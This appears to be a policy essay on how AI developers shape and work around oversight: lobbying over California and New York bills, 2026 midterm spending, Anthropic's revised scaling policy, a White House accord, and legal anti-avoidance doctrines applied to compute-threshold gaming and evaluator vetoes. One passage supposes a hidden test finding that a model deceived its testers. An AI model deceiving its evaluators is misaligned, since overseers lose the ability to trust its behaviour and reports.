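Companies can also influence rules through their safety work. In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) borrow a distinction from law professor Tim Wu's 2003 article on file-sharing software. Wu separated technology that helps people avoid an existing law from efforts to change the law, which he thought of mainly as lobbying. Yew and Judge argue that AI companies use technology both to avoid laws and to change them.

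Safety evaluations are one example. In 2024, when California was considering SB 1047, a bill on the most powerful AI models, Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that the immaturity of evaluation science was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". OpenAI had told the US government in 2023 that it should focus on helping risk evaluation mature. While legislators wait, companies develop the tests and make "if-then" commitments, which promise certain safeguards if a model shows certain abilities, so the industry will already have written a standard by the time officials want one.

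Companies present open releases of a model's weights as a contribution to shared research. According to Yew and Judge, companies can also use these releases to seek exemptions, such as the one for open-source models in the AI Act, and to gain control over the products that others build on their models.

These practices can also produce real safety information. Anyone can test an open model without an account that the developer might close, and METR's review of OpenAI's gpt-oss experiments led the company to change how it ran them. Yew and Judge argue that regulators who consider only the protective purpose of such measures will miss their other purpose, but they say they are not claiming that the measures fail to protect people.

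Amodei was also right that the science of testing AI models was immature. Evaluators still disagree about how long a proper test takes, and a law that fixed a pass mark in 2024 would have become outdated. But that is a poor reason to leave access voluntary. A legislature that doesn't know which tests are best can still require developers to let outsiders run some, which would help the science mature.

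SB 1047 would have provided some external oversight by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for amendments, got many of them, and then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it singled out large models regardless of how risky their uses were. A year later he signed SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed and which requires no audit.

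Most of the leading developers campaigned against the bill, and California lost the audit requirement it contained. Their opposition may have been decisive, but Newsom's stated objection was reasonable, and he could have reached it without them. The episode also shows that developers do not always want the same law.

A developer's support for a bill is good evidence against capture only if the bill would burden the developer. SB 53 imposed duties that Anthropic could already meet, since it published a safety framework and reports on its models. Supporting SB 813 or AB 1405, the two California bills on who may audit AI, would commit a developer to even less, because neither bill would have forced it to admit an auditor.

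### Money in the 2026 elections

Two networks of political committees spent heavily on AI policy in the 2026 midterm elections. Most of the figures below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, published soon after the vote.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Backers linked to developers | Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president | Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive |
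| What it wants | Light federal regulation and fewer state rules | Stricter regulation |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races not yet called | 10 of 17 |
| Race for New York's 12th district | $8 million against Alex Bores | $15 million for him |

*What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes the committees trying to block state AI rules as backed by OpenAI, but later accounts name Brockman, rather than the company, as the donor. He gave $25 million and cancelled a second gift of the same size after OpenAI employees objected. Anthropic is more directly involved on the other side. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei gave Public First $1 million and that Anthropic gave millions more to an associated nonprofit, on condition that none of it be spent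 on elections.

The AI-linked political networks disagree most about whether Congress should replace state AI laws with a single national system, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*. Companies' private requests are harder to establish. Fortune (2026) reported that in June 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed an executive order on AI from Donald Trump, and that OpenAI's head of global affairs said safety frameworks should develop "through democratic institutions". Few lobbyists would publicly disagree with that, so the statement is little evidence of what OpenAI asks for in private.

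Bores, the state legislator who was the architect of New York's RAISE Act, lost his primary in June. The network supporting him spent nearly twice as much as the one attacking him, so money alone can't explain his defeat, even though it looks like a developer's president helped to punish him for an oversight law. The law will take effect despite his loss.

Other results suggest that the spending bought little agreement. Leading the Future put more than $2 million into advertisements for Byron Donalds, the next governor of Florida, who then publicly backed state AI rules that the group's funders oppose. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, won election to Congress with Public First's help. Sledge found that only 5 per cent of the AI committees' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Campaign-finance observers told him that the groups had realised how unpopular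 AI had become.

Neither network's success rate measures its influence, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats who would have won anyway. Access to those candidates may still be valuable. To become law, most bills need 60 votes in the Senate as well as the support of the House and the president, so a group can stop one with only 41 senators on its side. A legislator who watched the campaign against Bores might also decide that an AI bill isn't worth the trouble, and nobody could count the bills that went unwritten for this reason.

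Spending in favour of regulation might also be capture. Birhane and colleagues' list includes political contributions regardless of the donor's aims. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to win rules that would hurt smaller competitors. SB 53 is weak support for that charge, since most of its duties fall only on the largest developers, including Anthropic. Asking whether a rule gives outsiders information or access they would otherwise lack is more useful than asking who paid for the campaign.

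### How Anthropic changed its promise to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of if-then commitments. If a model could, for example, give serious help to someone making a biological weapon, Anthropic had to have stronger safeguards ready. It also promised to pause training if its models were outgrowing its ability to protect them. Other developers adopted similar frameworks. In 2024, sixteen companies promised at the Seoul summit not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had set themselves.

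Anthropic's promise to pause always had exceptions. The 2023 policy allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards catastrophe. The October 2024 version also let it lower its safeguards if a competitor had passed the same danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic's board could change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the directors, and the company published each revision.

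Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026 and removed the company's commitment to pause development even if its competitors did not. Anthropic now says it will delay development if it has a significant lead over its competitors and considers the risk of catastrophe significant. Without such a lead, it may continue. The new version separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also adds a roadmap of safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models, and outsiders will review some of these reports.

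Anthropic's main reason was that a pause by one careful developer could make the world less safe, because the least careful companies would then set the pace and the developer that paused would find it harder to do useful research on the latest models. Anthropic added that its tests often did not clearly show whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that no company could provide some of the strongest safeguards alone. It said it could have defined those safeguards loosely enough to meet them easily, but that this would have defeated the policy's purpose. Anthropic revised the policy openly instead of taking this approach, which McBarnet would call creative compliance.

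These are serious reasons, and the open revision was better than a quiet redefinition. But a promise to pause would have mattered most under competition. Rivals rarely stop, so a promise that lapses whenever they are close behind will seldom constrain a developer.

The effect on oversight is mixed. Outsiders could once ask whether the required safeguards were in place, which was a fairly simple question. They now have to judge how far ahead Anthropic is and how significant the danger is, and Anthropic holds much of the evidence on both. But outsiders may learn more from the risk reports than they did from the old policy. METR published an assessment of the redactions in one such report, a check that few other developers have allowed.

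A revocable promise can do more damage if a legislature relies on it. Suppose lawmakers drop an audit requirement because developers have promised to stop when their safeguards fall short. If the developers withdraw the promise two years later, lawmakers will need a new bill, and the models will by then be more powerful. This could happen even if every company was sincere when it made the promise. There is no good evidence that a legislature has yet dropped a requirement for this reason, although companies have often cited their voluntary policies when arguing about regulation.

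California now makes such promises somewhat harder to abandon. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its published framework and to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. The developer can still weaken the framework at any time if it explains why. Anthropic keeps a separate framework for complying with SB 53, so dropping a commitment from its Responsible Scaling Policy does not necessarily change what California can enforce.

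### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes most of its terms. Each company promises to monitor its models, assign an internal team to check that the monitoring works, have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess it, and appoint a board committee to oversee the results.

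The auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended". As with the Illinois audits, weak controls could pass if they work as designed, because the company decides what it intends. The reports go to the board committee, and none of the terms quoted requires the company to publish them or send them to the government.

The accord also doesn't define who counts as independent. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality, and that one might hire the firm that helped design its controls. Desai's firm sells AI assurance and would benefit from stricter standards, but the accord does leave this gap. The Illinois law, by contrast, sets rules on the auditor's financial independence.

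According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord names no government-appointed auditor and no common method of testing. Instead, the companies will meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. Yew and Judge had warned of something similar a year earlier, though the accord also says it may make sense to turn its steps into law as the technology develops.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary, while Trump called it "morally binding". The accord created no new legal duty, and no official can fine a company for ignoring it.

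The administration has nevertheless begun to put it into practice. Gold (2026) reports in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that a White House task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gives it until about mid-February 2027 to advise on how the government should handle AI. The task force commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. On 3 December it met the signatories and agreed the dates below. These dates come from the White House statement summarised in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

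| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim" to have the board committee meet to review compliance |

A deadline makes it much easier to check whether a company has kept its promise, but it doesn't make the promise enforceable. The Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) still calls the accord nonbinding. Anthropic and OpenAI may be able to meet the auditor deadline with the evaluators they admitted in the autumn, so the other signatories' choices will show more about whether the accord has changed anything.

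### When a broken promise becomes deception

A company that breaks a public promise has not necessarily deceived anyone in the legal sense. Under section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, the Commission can act against a statement or omission that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It need not prove that the company meant to deceive. But someone who sues for fraud over a promise usually has to prove that the company never intended to keep it.

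Whether a company can lawfully change a promise may depend on when it makes the change. Gateway Learning, which sold the reading course Hooked on Phonics, promised customers that it would not share their personal information without consent. It then rented the information to marketers, and later revised its privacy policy and applied the new terms to data it had already collected. In 2004 the Federal Trade Commission alleged that the company had acted deceptively by breaking the promise and unfairly by applying the new terms retroactively, and Gateway settled.

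Anthropic announced its revision and applied it to future decisions. A complaint would be stronger against a developer that secretly stopped following a safety policy while still advertising it to customers.

It may be hard to show that a safety promise matters to consumers. In July 2023 OpenAI promised to spend the next four years devoting 20 per cent of the computing power it had already secured to research on controlling superintelligent AI. Fortune reported in 2024 that the research team had repeatedly failed to get the computing power it asked for, and OpenAI broke up the team that May. The promise was specific, but probably few people chose ChatGPT because of it. Researchers who took jobs on the team had more reason to rely on it, but they would have had to prove that OpenAI never meant to keep it.

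Some courts have taken a broad view of what matters to buyers. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), California's Supreme Court held that consumer law could apply to Nike's public statements about working conditions in its suppliers' factories, even though the statements did not describe the shoes. The parties settled before any court decided whether the statements were false. A developer that used its safety commitments to attract customers could face a similar claim, but the argument is untested.

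Vague promises are much safer for the company that makes them. In 2017 a federal appeals court rejected a lawsuit that Hewlett-Packard shareholders brought after the chief executive broke the company's ethics code, because the court considered the code aspirational. This gives lawyers a reason to replace "will" with "aim to", the phrase the White House statement uses about board committees. A rule against deception can therefore discourage the precise commitments that outsiders most need.

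SB 53 avoids part of this problem by forbidding large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they are following their own frameworks. Nobody has to show that a consumer relied on a statement, but the developer has a defence if it spoke reasonably and in good faith. In February 2026 the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI denied breaking the law and said the framework's wording was ambiguous. A developer may therefore benefit from drafting such promises loosely, even under a statute written for them.

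Likewise, a signatory to the accord that hires no auditor by the 31 December deadline will have broken its promise, but probably not the law. If it tells customers in January that an independent auditor has checked its controls, it will have made a false statement about a past event, which is much easier to challenge than a broken promise.

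## Whether a general legal standard can cover what no specific rule forbids

Legislators could forbid developers to defeat the purpose of existing rules, rather than write a separate rule against each tactic for working around them. Officials and courts would then decide what that means in each case. Tax authorities, consumer regulators and competition officials already work with laws of roughly this kind.

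### What rules and standards cost

A speed limit of 70 miles an hour is a rule because drivers can know exactly what it requires before they set off, whereas a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed is a standard because a court decides afterwards what was unreasonable. In *Rules Versus Standards*, an economic analysis of this choice, Kaplow (1992) argues that rules cost more to write because lawmakers have to work out the answers in advance. Standards cost more to use, because everyone who wants to comply has to predict what a court will think, and the court then has to decide.

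Whether a rule or a standard is cheaper depends largely on how often the question comes up. In an invented example, a rule costs $1 million to write and $1,000 to apply in each case, while a standard costs $100,000 to write and $10,000 to apply. Over 100 cases, both cost $1.1 million in total. With fewer cases the standard is cheaper, and with more the rule is.

Frontier AI has few developers, so many disputes about oversight will be rare and unlike one another, which favours standards over rules. A rule is better suited to counting the computation that went into a model, because the same question arises with every large training run. People are also more likely to follow a rule, because they can easily find out what it requires.

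Once a general standard forbids a tactic, the tactic is no longer an example of lawful conduct that undermines oversight. Critics who now call a developer's conduct lawful but unacceptable would have to prove that it was unlawful, and the developer might not know whether it was until a court ruled. Some standards make this uncertainty less harsh by cancelling whatever a person gained from the tactic without punishing them for it.

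### Britain's anti-abuse rule

Britain's general anti-abuse rule (GAAR) is its version of other countries' general anti-avoidance rules. Parliament enacted it in the Finance Act 2013, and it covers income tax, corporation tax, inheritance tax and several others.

To use the UK's general anti-abuse rule, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, must show that a main purpose of an arrangement was to get a tax advantage, and that the arrangement "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action". Lawyers call this second requirement the double reasonableness test. A judge who thinks a scheme is unreasonable must still allow it under the rule if someone else could reasonably disagree.

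The judge must consider whether the scheme's results fit the policy behind the tax law, whether the scheme involves contrived or abnormal steps, and whether its users meant to exploit a shortcoming in the law. If HMRC had already accepted the practice, that counts in the taxpayer's favour. When HMRC wins, it cancels the tax advantage and, since 2016, can also charge a penalty of 60 per cent of that advantage.

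Before the rule took effect, the law firm Macfarlanes warned in *The GAAR* (2012) that a test based on reasonableness, rather than artificiality, would make normal tax planning uncertain. HMRC has mostly used the rule against fairly obvious targets. It generally has to consult an expert panel before applying the rule. Tax Adviser's *A review of cases that have gone to the GAAR panel* (2022) counted 19 published opinions from the panel, at least 80 per cent of which concerned contrived employment schemes. HMRC had applied these opinions in more than 3,700 notices, because many people had bought similar schemes.

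The panel first sided with a taxpayer in April 2022. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons (2022), a company had lent £10.8 million to its majority shareholder and would have owed tax if the loans had stayed unpaid for more than nine months after its financial year ended. Shortly before that deadline, the shareholder repaid them with money borrowed from the company's own subsidiary.

The panel found that the arrangement "clearly set out to defeat the policy objectives" of the law and exploited a shortcoming in it. The panel still called the arrangement reasonable, partly because none of the steps was contrived or abnormal. Parliament had also left loans between group companies out of the relevant provisions, and the panel thought this gap was too "big and obvious" for the GAAR to fill. An AI developer could make the same argument if it used a gap that legislators could easily have seen.

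The panel still rejects schemes that are more artificial. For example, in HMRC's *GAAR Advisory Panel opinion of 29 July 2026* (2026), it found against an arrangement that used "dual payments" to disguise people's pay.

### Abuse of law in the European Union

The EU's top court developed a similar standard from a case about potato starch. In 1987 a German company, Emsland-Stärke, exported starch products to Switzerland and claimed the European farm subsidy for exports. The goods went back to Germany unaltered, on the same transport, as soon as they had cleared Swiss customs. The company had met every formal condition for the subsidy.

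In 2000 the Court of Justice held that conduct like this could be an abuse if the company had met the rules' formal conditions without achieving the rules' purpose (the objective element) and had intended to gain an advantage by creating those conditions artificially (the subjective element). The court left the German judges to decide whether Emsland-Stärke had done so.

In *Halifax* (2006) the court adapted this test to value-added tax. Halifax, a British bank, could recover less than 5 per cent of the tax it paid on new call centres, so it routed the building work through subsidiaries to try to recover all of it. The court said such a scheme is abusive if it produces a tax advantage contrary to the law's purpose and objective factors show that the advantage was its essential aim. A scheme that may have another explanation is not abusive. The test is therefore harder for officials to meet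 than the British one, under which a tax advantage need only be one of the main purposes.

European judges have since used the doctrine widely but have also limited it. Cadbury Schweppes set up subsidiaries in Dublin because Ireland taxed their profits at a lower rate. In 2006 the court held that this was not abusive in itself. Britain could tax the profits only if the arrangement was "wholly artificial", which a genuine business with its own premises and staff would not be.

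### Unfairness in the United States

The US Federal Trade Commission can act against an unfair business practice even if no specific rule forbids it. Under a test Congress added to the Federal Trade Commission Act in 1994, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid, and if benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh that injury. The Commission does not have to prove that the company intended harm.

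The Federal Trade Commission has applied its unfairness test to problems that Congress never mentioned, such as poor data security. After hackers broke into Wyndham's hotel systems three times, a federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that weak security could be unfair. But in 2018 another appeals court threw out an order telling LabMD, a medical laboratory, to maintain "reasonable" security, because the order did not specify what the company had to do. A court may therefore accept an open standard when judging past conduct but require a precise rule for future conduct.

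The test's meaning also depends on who runs the Commission. In 2024 the Commission issued an order against Rytr, an AI writing service, partly on the ground that it was unfair to offer a tool likely to flood the market with fake reviews. In December 2025, under new leadership, it set the order aside.

### Anti-circumvention in digital markets

The EU's Digital Markets Act places special duties on "gatekeepers", the companies that run the largest online platforms. Under Article 13, a company may not split up its services to stay below the gatekeeper thresholds. A gatekeeper may not do anything that undermines effective compliance with its main duties, whether through contracts, technology or product design. If it does, the European Commission can specify what it must do instead.

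Apple argued in 2023 that Safari was three browsers, for phones, tablets and computers, and that only the phone version was large enough to be regulated under the EU's Digital Markets Act. The Commission treated them as one. However, its first fines under the Act, €500 million for Apple and €200 million for Meta in April 2025, were for breaches of specific duties. Article 13's broader ban on circumvention is still largely untested.

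### A model just under the threshold

Suppose a developer forecasts that training a model with 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations would make it noticeably better, but stops at 9.8 × 10²⁴ to remain below the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A rival uses 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, partly to generate training data. The Commission's guidelines do not count computation used to generate public data, so before adding up its total, the rival puts the data on an obscure web page for one afternoon. It then reports 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

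The table shows how the two might fare if AI law borrowed each test.

| Test | Developer that stops early | Rival that publishes its data for an afternoon |
|---|---|---|
| British double reasonableness | Probably allowed, because building a smaller model is a reasonable thing to do | Probably caught, because the publication is a contrived step |
| EU abuse of law | Probably allowed, because the model is smaller and cheaper to train | Probably caught, if the model is as capable as those the threshold is meant to cover |
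| US unfairness | Allowed, unless officials can show that injury is likely | The same |
| Ban on splitting to avoid a threshold | Allowed, because the developer has split nothing | Probably allowed, for the same reason |
| Ban on undermining duties | Allowed, because a model below the threshold carries none of the extra duties | Allowed, unless the ban also covers how developers measure computation |

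A developer that stops training early has built a genuinely smaller model, much as Cadbury Schweppes could have had a genuine business in Dublin. A regulator would also struggle to prove why the developer stopped without seeing its internal forecasts.

British courts have had this kind of difficulty with tax. Ross Martin's *Property incorporation schemes were not notifiable under DOTAS* reports that in 2026 a tribunal cancelled the reference numbers HMRC had given to two schemes for moving rental property into companies. HMRC thought the promoters should have disclosed the schemes as tax avoidance, but the tribunal decided that the schemes' main purpose was not a tax advantage. The case concerned disclosure rules rather than the general anti-abuse rule (GAAR). Tax Policy Associates (2026) questions the tribunal's reasoning about purpose and notes that a decision at this level sets no precedent.

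The rival's purpose would be much easier to prove, because hardly anyone has another reason to publish valuable data for one afternoon. But if the rival had left the data online permanently and invited researchers to use them, it could plausibly say it was contributing to open science. The counted total would be just as low, and officials would have much more trouble calling the publication artificial.

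The EU test's objective element is harder to prove for AI than for potato starch, whose return was easy to observe. To prove that the threshold's purpose had been defeated, officials would have to show that a model had the capabilities that worried legislators, which would probably mean testing it.

The unfairness test fits this case poorly because staying under a threshold does not by itself injure anyone. The Commission would have to show that the safety work the developer avoided would probably have prevented a substantial injury, and weigh that injury against the benefits of a cheaper model.

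### A veto over bad findings

Suppose a developer's contract lets it forbid an evaluator to publish any unfavourable finding. If the evaluation is voluntary and no law depends on it, the two European tests and the British one give little basis for objecting to the veto, because it defeats no rule's purpose. They give a stronger basis if a law requires large developers to obtain an independent evaluation and publish a summary, because the veto could then defeat that law's purpose.

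Under the British test, an official would ask whether the developer wanted the veto mainly to appear to comply without publishing bad news, and then whether anyone could reasonably regard the clause as reasonable. A developer may need to protect trade secrets, but this veto would also cover an embarrassing test result that revealed no secret, and it would not protect a secret in a favourable one. The veto would therefore probably fail the test.

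The result under the EU test would probably be the same. The developer would have met the formal requirement, but the public could not learn what the evaluation was meant to show. The wording of the veto would be good evidence of the developer's aim.

The Digital Markets Act's approach would be the easiest to apply because officials could concentrate on the effect of a contract clause. Letting a developer veto unfavourable findings would undermine a duty to publish them, whatever the developer's motive. A similar ban in AI law would have to allow redactions for genuine secrets, or it might also prohibit reasonable contracts.

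A sensible lawyer would probably draft the clause to require written approval before publication, as OpenAI's 2025 terms did, without mentioning unfavourable findings. Officials would then have to infer the purpose from how the developer used its power, and they would need to see the findings it had blocked. If they could demand every draft, they might notice that the developer approved ten favourable results within a week and left two bad ones unanswered for months, a pattern they could not see from published reports alone.

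The unfairness test could apply even if the evaluation was voluntary, because the test does not depend on another rule. In a partial precedent from 2018, a federal court agreed with the Commission that Roca Labs had acted unfairly by selling weight-loss products under terms that barred customers from criticising them. The terms had deprived other buyers of information that might have stopped them from wasting their money.

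Consumers cannot avoid a danger they have not heard about, so the developer's veto would probably meet that part of the test. Substantial injury would be harder to prove. If the hidden finding was that a model often gave dangerous medical advice, the Commission could point to the people likely to follow it. The link to consumer injury would be much weaker if the finding was that the model sometimes deceived its testers, although a safety researcher might consider that more important.

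A 2003 New York case was even closer to the evaluator's situation. Network Associates, a software company, had told customers that they could not publish reviews or benchmark results without its consent, and the court stopped it from using that wording. The judge was mainly concerned that customers might mistake the restriction for a legal regulation. The ruling therefore did not ban such clauses in general, and a well-advised developer could word one to avoid that confusion.

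### What AI laws contain

The EU's AI Act has no general ban on circumvention comparable to Article 13 of the Digital Markets Act. Article 80 has a narrower one, which lets authorities fine a company that deliberately misclassifies an AI system as not high-risk to avoid the requirements. That would apply to the maker of a hiring tool, but it does not cover a general-purpose model kept under the computing threshold.

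The EU courts' abuse doctrine might cover conduct that no specific rule forbids, because it is a general principle of EU law rather than part of a tax statute. It is untested in AI safety, and most of the leading cases concern money that a person claimed or avoided paying, so a court might hesitate to use it against a developer that merely stayed outside the scope of safety duties.

The wording of the code of practice is more helpful. Under its safety chapter, companies are expected to interpret their commitments in light of the objective of assessing and reducing systemic risk. A company that signed the code but gave itself a veto over an evaluator's bad findings would struggle to reconcile the veto with that objective. But the code is voluntary, and this passage is presumably meant to guide interpretation rather than create a separate offence.

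California's SB 53 closes some gaps with specific rules rather than a general standard. It counts computation from later fine-tuning, as well as the original training run, toward its threshold of 10²⁶ operations. It also adds together the revenue of affiliated companies, so a developer cannot avoid the $500 million threshold by splitting itself in two. Neither rule would cover a developer that trained a model with slightly fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

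SB 53's closest provision to a broad standard is its ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The ban might apply to the veto if a developer published an evaluator's reassuring findings and left out the alarming ones. It would be less useful if the developer published none of the findings but accurately reported that an outside evaluator had taken part.

New York's RAISE Act does not appear to have a general anti-circumvention clause either. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 addressed one known gap by covering models distilled from a frontier model if training them cost more than $5 million. That provision would not have covered a small model trained from scratch, and the state has since amended the Act.

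### A simulation of firms that learn the rules

*When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (Xufeng He, 2026) uses a computer simulation to provide some evidence about how firms might respond to clearer rules. Each simulated market has 80 firms, which choose among seven strategies ranging from doing more than the law requires to openly breaking it. The firms learn by trial and error and by copying successful competitors. A regulator audits them, and customers respond to price, quality and perceived risk.

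The simulation compares a vague rule with a "computable" one, which software can read and check. It also includes three regimes in which the regulator responds to what happens. Each regime ran 30 times for 240 rounds, and the results come from the last 30 per cent of those rounds.

| Regime | Firms just inside the legal line | Firms over the line | Consumer harm (index) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague rule, never updated | 36.7% | 22.3% | 0.175 |
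| Clear rule, never updated | 41.1% | 27.1% | 0.202 |
| Clear rule, updated in response to problems | 40.9% | 22.4% | 0.194 |
| Clear rule, with a regulator that learns by trial and error | 38.2% | 18.5% | 0.183 |
| Clear rule, updated, with anti-gaming measures | 38.0% | 21.1% | 0.177 |

When the rule was clear, more firms clustered just inside the line and consumers suffered more harm. Better measurement might have created the clustering by showing more precisely where firms already stood, so the simulation tracked firms' actual conduct separately from what the regulator could see. When only the measurement improved, 37.6 per cent of firms were near the line. Most of the increase therefore came from changes in behaviour.

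Updating the rule reduced harm slightly but had no reliable effect on clustering, because firms looked for the new line. Two anti-gaming measures worked better without increasing the expected number of audits. One made audits less predictable, and the other triggered a review when signs of harm appeared, even if a firm had kept to the rule. Removing the reviews raised harm from 0.177 to 0.197, while removing the randomness raised it only to 0.179. With both measures in place, about 80 per cent of firms still used strategies at or beyond the edge of the rule.

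These results depend on numbers that the paper's author chose rather than observed. The simulation assumes that edge strategies are cheaper and more harmful, and that firms copy one another more readily when rules are clear. Its regulator is also weak, detecting violations by about 4 per cent of firms in a typical round when 27 per cent were breaking the rules. The simulation has no courts, lawyers or lobbyists. It shows that clear rules could encourage gaming under these conditions, as the paper says, but it can't show how often real firms game them.

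The vague rule in the simulation has a fixed line that firms cannot see clearly. It isn't a standard in Kaplow's sense either, because a court applying a standard decides afterwards where the line should have been. The reviews triggered by harm work more like a standard, so the better results with them modestly support combining a clear threshold with a check on what firms do.

### Fair notice

The main objection to all these standards is that they give too little fair notice. A developer planning a training run could hardly predict what a judge would consider artificial three years later.

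Courts have sometimes rejected the argument that a general standard gives too little warning of what it forbids. Wyndham complained that the Federal Trade Commission had never said what security it required. The appeals court answered that the company needed only fair notice that its conduct could fall within the statute, and had little excuse for surprise after being hacked a second time. In *Cussens* (2017), the EU's top court even allowed Ireland to apply the abuse doctrine to a property scheme from 2002. That result is hard on anyone who had relied on the wording of the law, since *Halifax* did not apply the doctrine to value added tax until four years after the scheme.

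Advance rulings would give developers more certainty. Australia's tax office will tell taxpayers whether its anti-avoidance rule covers a planned transaction, but Britain has no formal equivalent for its general anti-abuse rule. Under the Digital Markets Act, gatekeepers can ask the Commission to discuss whether a planned measure would comply, but the Commission can decline. An AI regulator could tell a developer before a training run whether briefly publishing data would reduce its counted total, or tell an evaluator whether a contract left it independent enough.

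Each ruling would have to be valid only if the developer had disclosed all the relevant facts. The regulator should also publish an anonymised version, so that competitors and the public could see what it had allowed. Companies might search the published rulings for new limits they could go right up to, as British companies did with the examples in accounting standards, so the regulator would need to be able to change its position for future cases.

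Expert panels can help stop officials from calling everything they dislike abusive. HMRC, the UK tax authority, generally cannot use the general anti-abuse rule until the panel has given an opinion. The opinion is not binding, but a court must take it into account, and HMRC still has to prove its case. The court must also consider any official guidance that the panel had approved when the taxpayer acted.

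The membership of such a panel is bound to be controversial. When Britain's panel began work, Tax Research UK warned in *The new General Anti-Abuse Rule panel is all from the tax profession* (2013) that a single member who thought a scheme reasonable could effectively veto HMRC's case. That fear looks exaggerated, since every case referred before April 2019 ended in HMRC's favour, though HMRC chose which cases to refer. Taxpayers might instead worry that the panel favours HMRC, because HMRC's commissioners appoint its members, according to the panel's official page, *General Anti-Abuse Rule (GAAR) Advisory Panel*.

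An AI panel would have both problems, because many people with the right expertise work for developers or depend on them for access. The members of the EU's scientific panel, which can alert the Commission to risky models, must be independent of AI providers. Legislators could also ask that panel for opinions on suspected circumvention.

Fair notice matters less when the developer loses only what it gained. In *Emsland-Stärke* the court said that having to repay a subsidy was not a penalty and so did not need the clear legal basis that a penalty would. AI law could likewise apply the extra safety duties to the rival's model from the date of the decision, with no fine for the period before it. If a developer had vetoed an evaluator's unfavorable findings, the regulator could decide that the evaluation did not count as independent and require another one.

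## Whether professional norms can classify lawful conduct

A profession can judge lawful conduct to be bad, often years before legislators consider it, while a court can only decide whether a developer broke the law. Scientists have long had a category for lawful but bad conduct, and their experience helps to show whether naming a practice makes people stop doing it.

### Questionable research practices

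American federal policy defines research misconduct as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. A psychologist who measures ten outcomes and reports only the two that fit her theory has done none of these, but her readers will think the evidence is stronger than it is. In 1992 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences created a separate category, "questionable research practices", for acts that violate the traditional values of research and may damage research but are not misconduct.

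Twenty years later, John, Loewenstein and Prelec tried to measure how common such acts were, in *Measuring the Prevalence of Questionable Research Practices With Incentives for Truth Telling* (2012). They emailed 5,964 psychologists at major American universities, and 2,155 responded. Respondents said whether they had ever engaged in each of ten practices, and guessed how many colleagues had and how many of those would admit it. The researchers told some participants that truthful answers would increase a donation to charity, and judged truthfulness with a scoring rule that favours answers more common than people predict. Those who admitted a practice also rated it from 0 (not defensible) to 2 (defensible).

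| Practice | Admitted it, with the incentive | Average defensibility |
|---|---|---|
| Not reporting everything a study measured | 67% | 1.84 |
| Collecting more data after checking whether the results were significant | 58% | 1.79 |
| Reporting only the studies that "worked" | 50% | 1.66 |
| Presenting an unexpected finding as one predicted from the start | 35% | 1.50 |
| Falsifying data | 1.7% | 0.16 |

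These ratings are probably generous because people were judging their own conduct. But they still rated falsification far below everything else, which supports a category between fraud and good practice.

The admission rates are less reliable. Fiedler and Schwarz (2016) objected that someone who used a practice once in a long career counts the same as someone who uses it in every study. They also thought the wording covered innocent behaviour, such as leaving out a measure that had nothing to do with the paper. Their own survey of how often German psychologists used these practices produced much lower estimates. A survey of whether AI developers had ever redacted an evaluator's report would have both problems.

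Psychologists did change how they worked, although the survey was only one reason. In 2011 Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn had shown by simulation that combining four common liberties with data could raise the false-positive rate from 5 to 61 per cent. From 2014 the journal *Psychological Science* required authors to confirm that they had disclosed all their exclusions, conditions and relevant measures. More researchers also began to preregister their studies, recording the hypothesis and planned analysis before seeing the data.

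Some journals go further and accept a paper based on its plan, before anyone knows the results. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) found that the results supported the first hypothesis in 44 per cent of 71 such papers in psychology, compared with 96 per cent of 152 ordinary ones. Part of the gap may arise because researchers choose this format for ideas they doubt, but it is hard to believe that ordinary papers were right 96 per cent of the time. Researchers who preregister their studies also often depart from their plans without fully disclosing it.

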